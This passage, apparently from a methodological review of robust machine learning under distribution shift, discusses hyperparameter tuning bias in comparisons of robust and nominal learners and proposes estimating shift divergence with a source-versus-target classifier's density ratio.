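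Defenders of robust methods can fairly reply that tuning on source data has the opposite bias, because it favours a radius near zero. In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings on source data. They also gave each method 200 configurations, which robust methods had to spread over the radius as well as the network's ordinary settings. Tuning on target data helped the tree ensembles too, so the benefit is not limited to robust methods.

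Neither practice reproduces the choice a learner faces. A fair test would set the radius with information available before deployment, such as the size of past shifts. Brenner and Amin did something similar by limiting how much each method could add to costs on unshifted data. If the robust learner may use target data, the nominal learner should be retrained on the same data. Retraining can be a strong alternative. Liu and colleagues found that adding 250 target cases to the training data worked better when the cases came from the group whose relation had changed most than when they were a random sample.

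### Measurements that would settle the question

Li and colleagues write that real shifts often don't follow the worst-case direction, and the tabular results are consistent with this. But none of these studies reports the divergence, the direction of the shift, the radius and the excess risk of both rules together. Liu and colleagues come closest to reporting excess risk. For tree ensembles, they calculate the percentage by which the source model's error in the target exceeds that of the best model trained there. This percentage was small in five older tests that move from the largest demographic group to the smallest, so a robust method could have improved only slightly on the source model.

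Researchers could estimate most of the missing quantities with a tool that Cai and colleagues already use, a classifier that tells source cases from target cases. They would have to train it on inputs and labels together. With equal numbers of cases from each side, if π is the estimated probability that a case comes from the target, the density ratio is

w = π/(1 − π).

The average of log w over target cases estimates D. The sign of the covariance between w and L_a − L_r over source cases shows which of the two rules the shift favors. If the classifier is almost certain that some cases come from the target, the source may never have contained such inputs, and any finite estimate of D is then doubtful.

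Such a study would also have to include shifts that leave accuracy unchanged or improve it, because the robust rule's caution is a disadvantage there. For methods that set a temperature, it should report the implied radius at the end of training. With enough pairs of places or years, researchers could check whether the robust rule outperforms the nominal rule after harmful shifts whenever ρ is below 4D, as it does in the exposure problem. They could also count how many real shifts are harmful.
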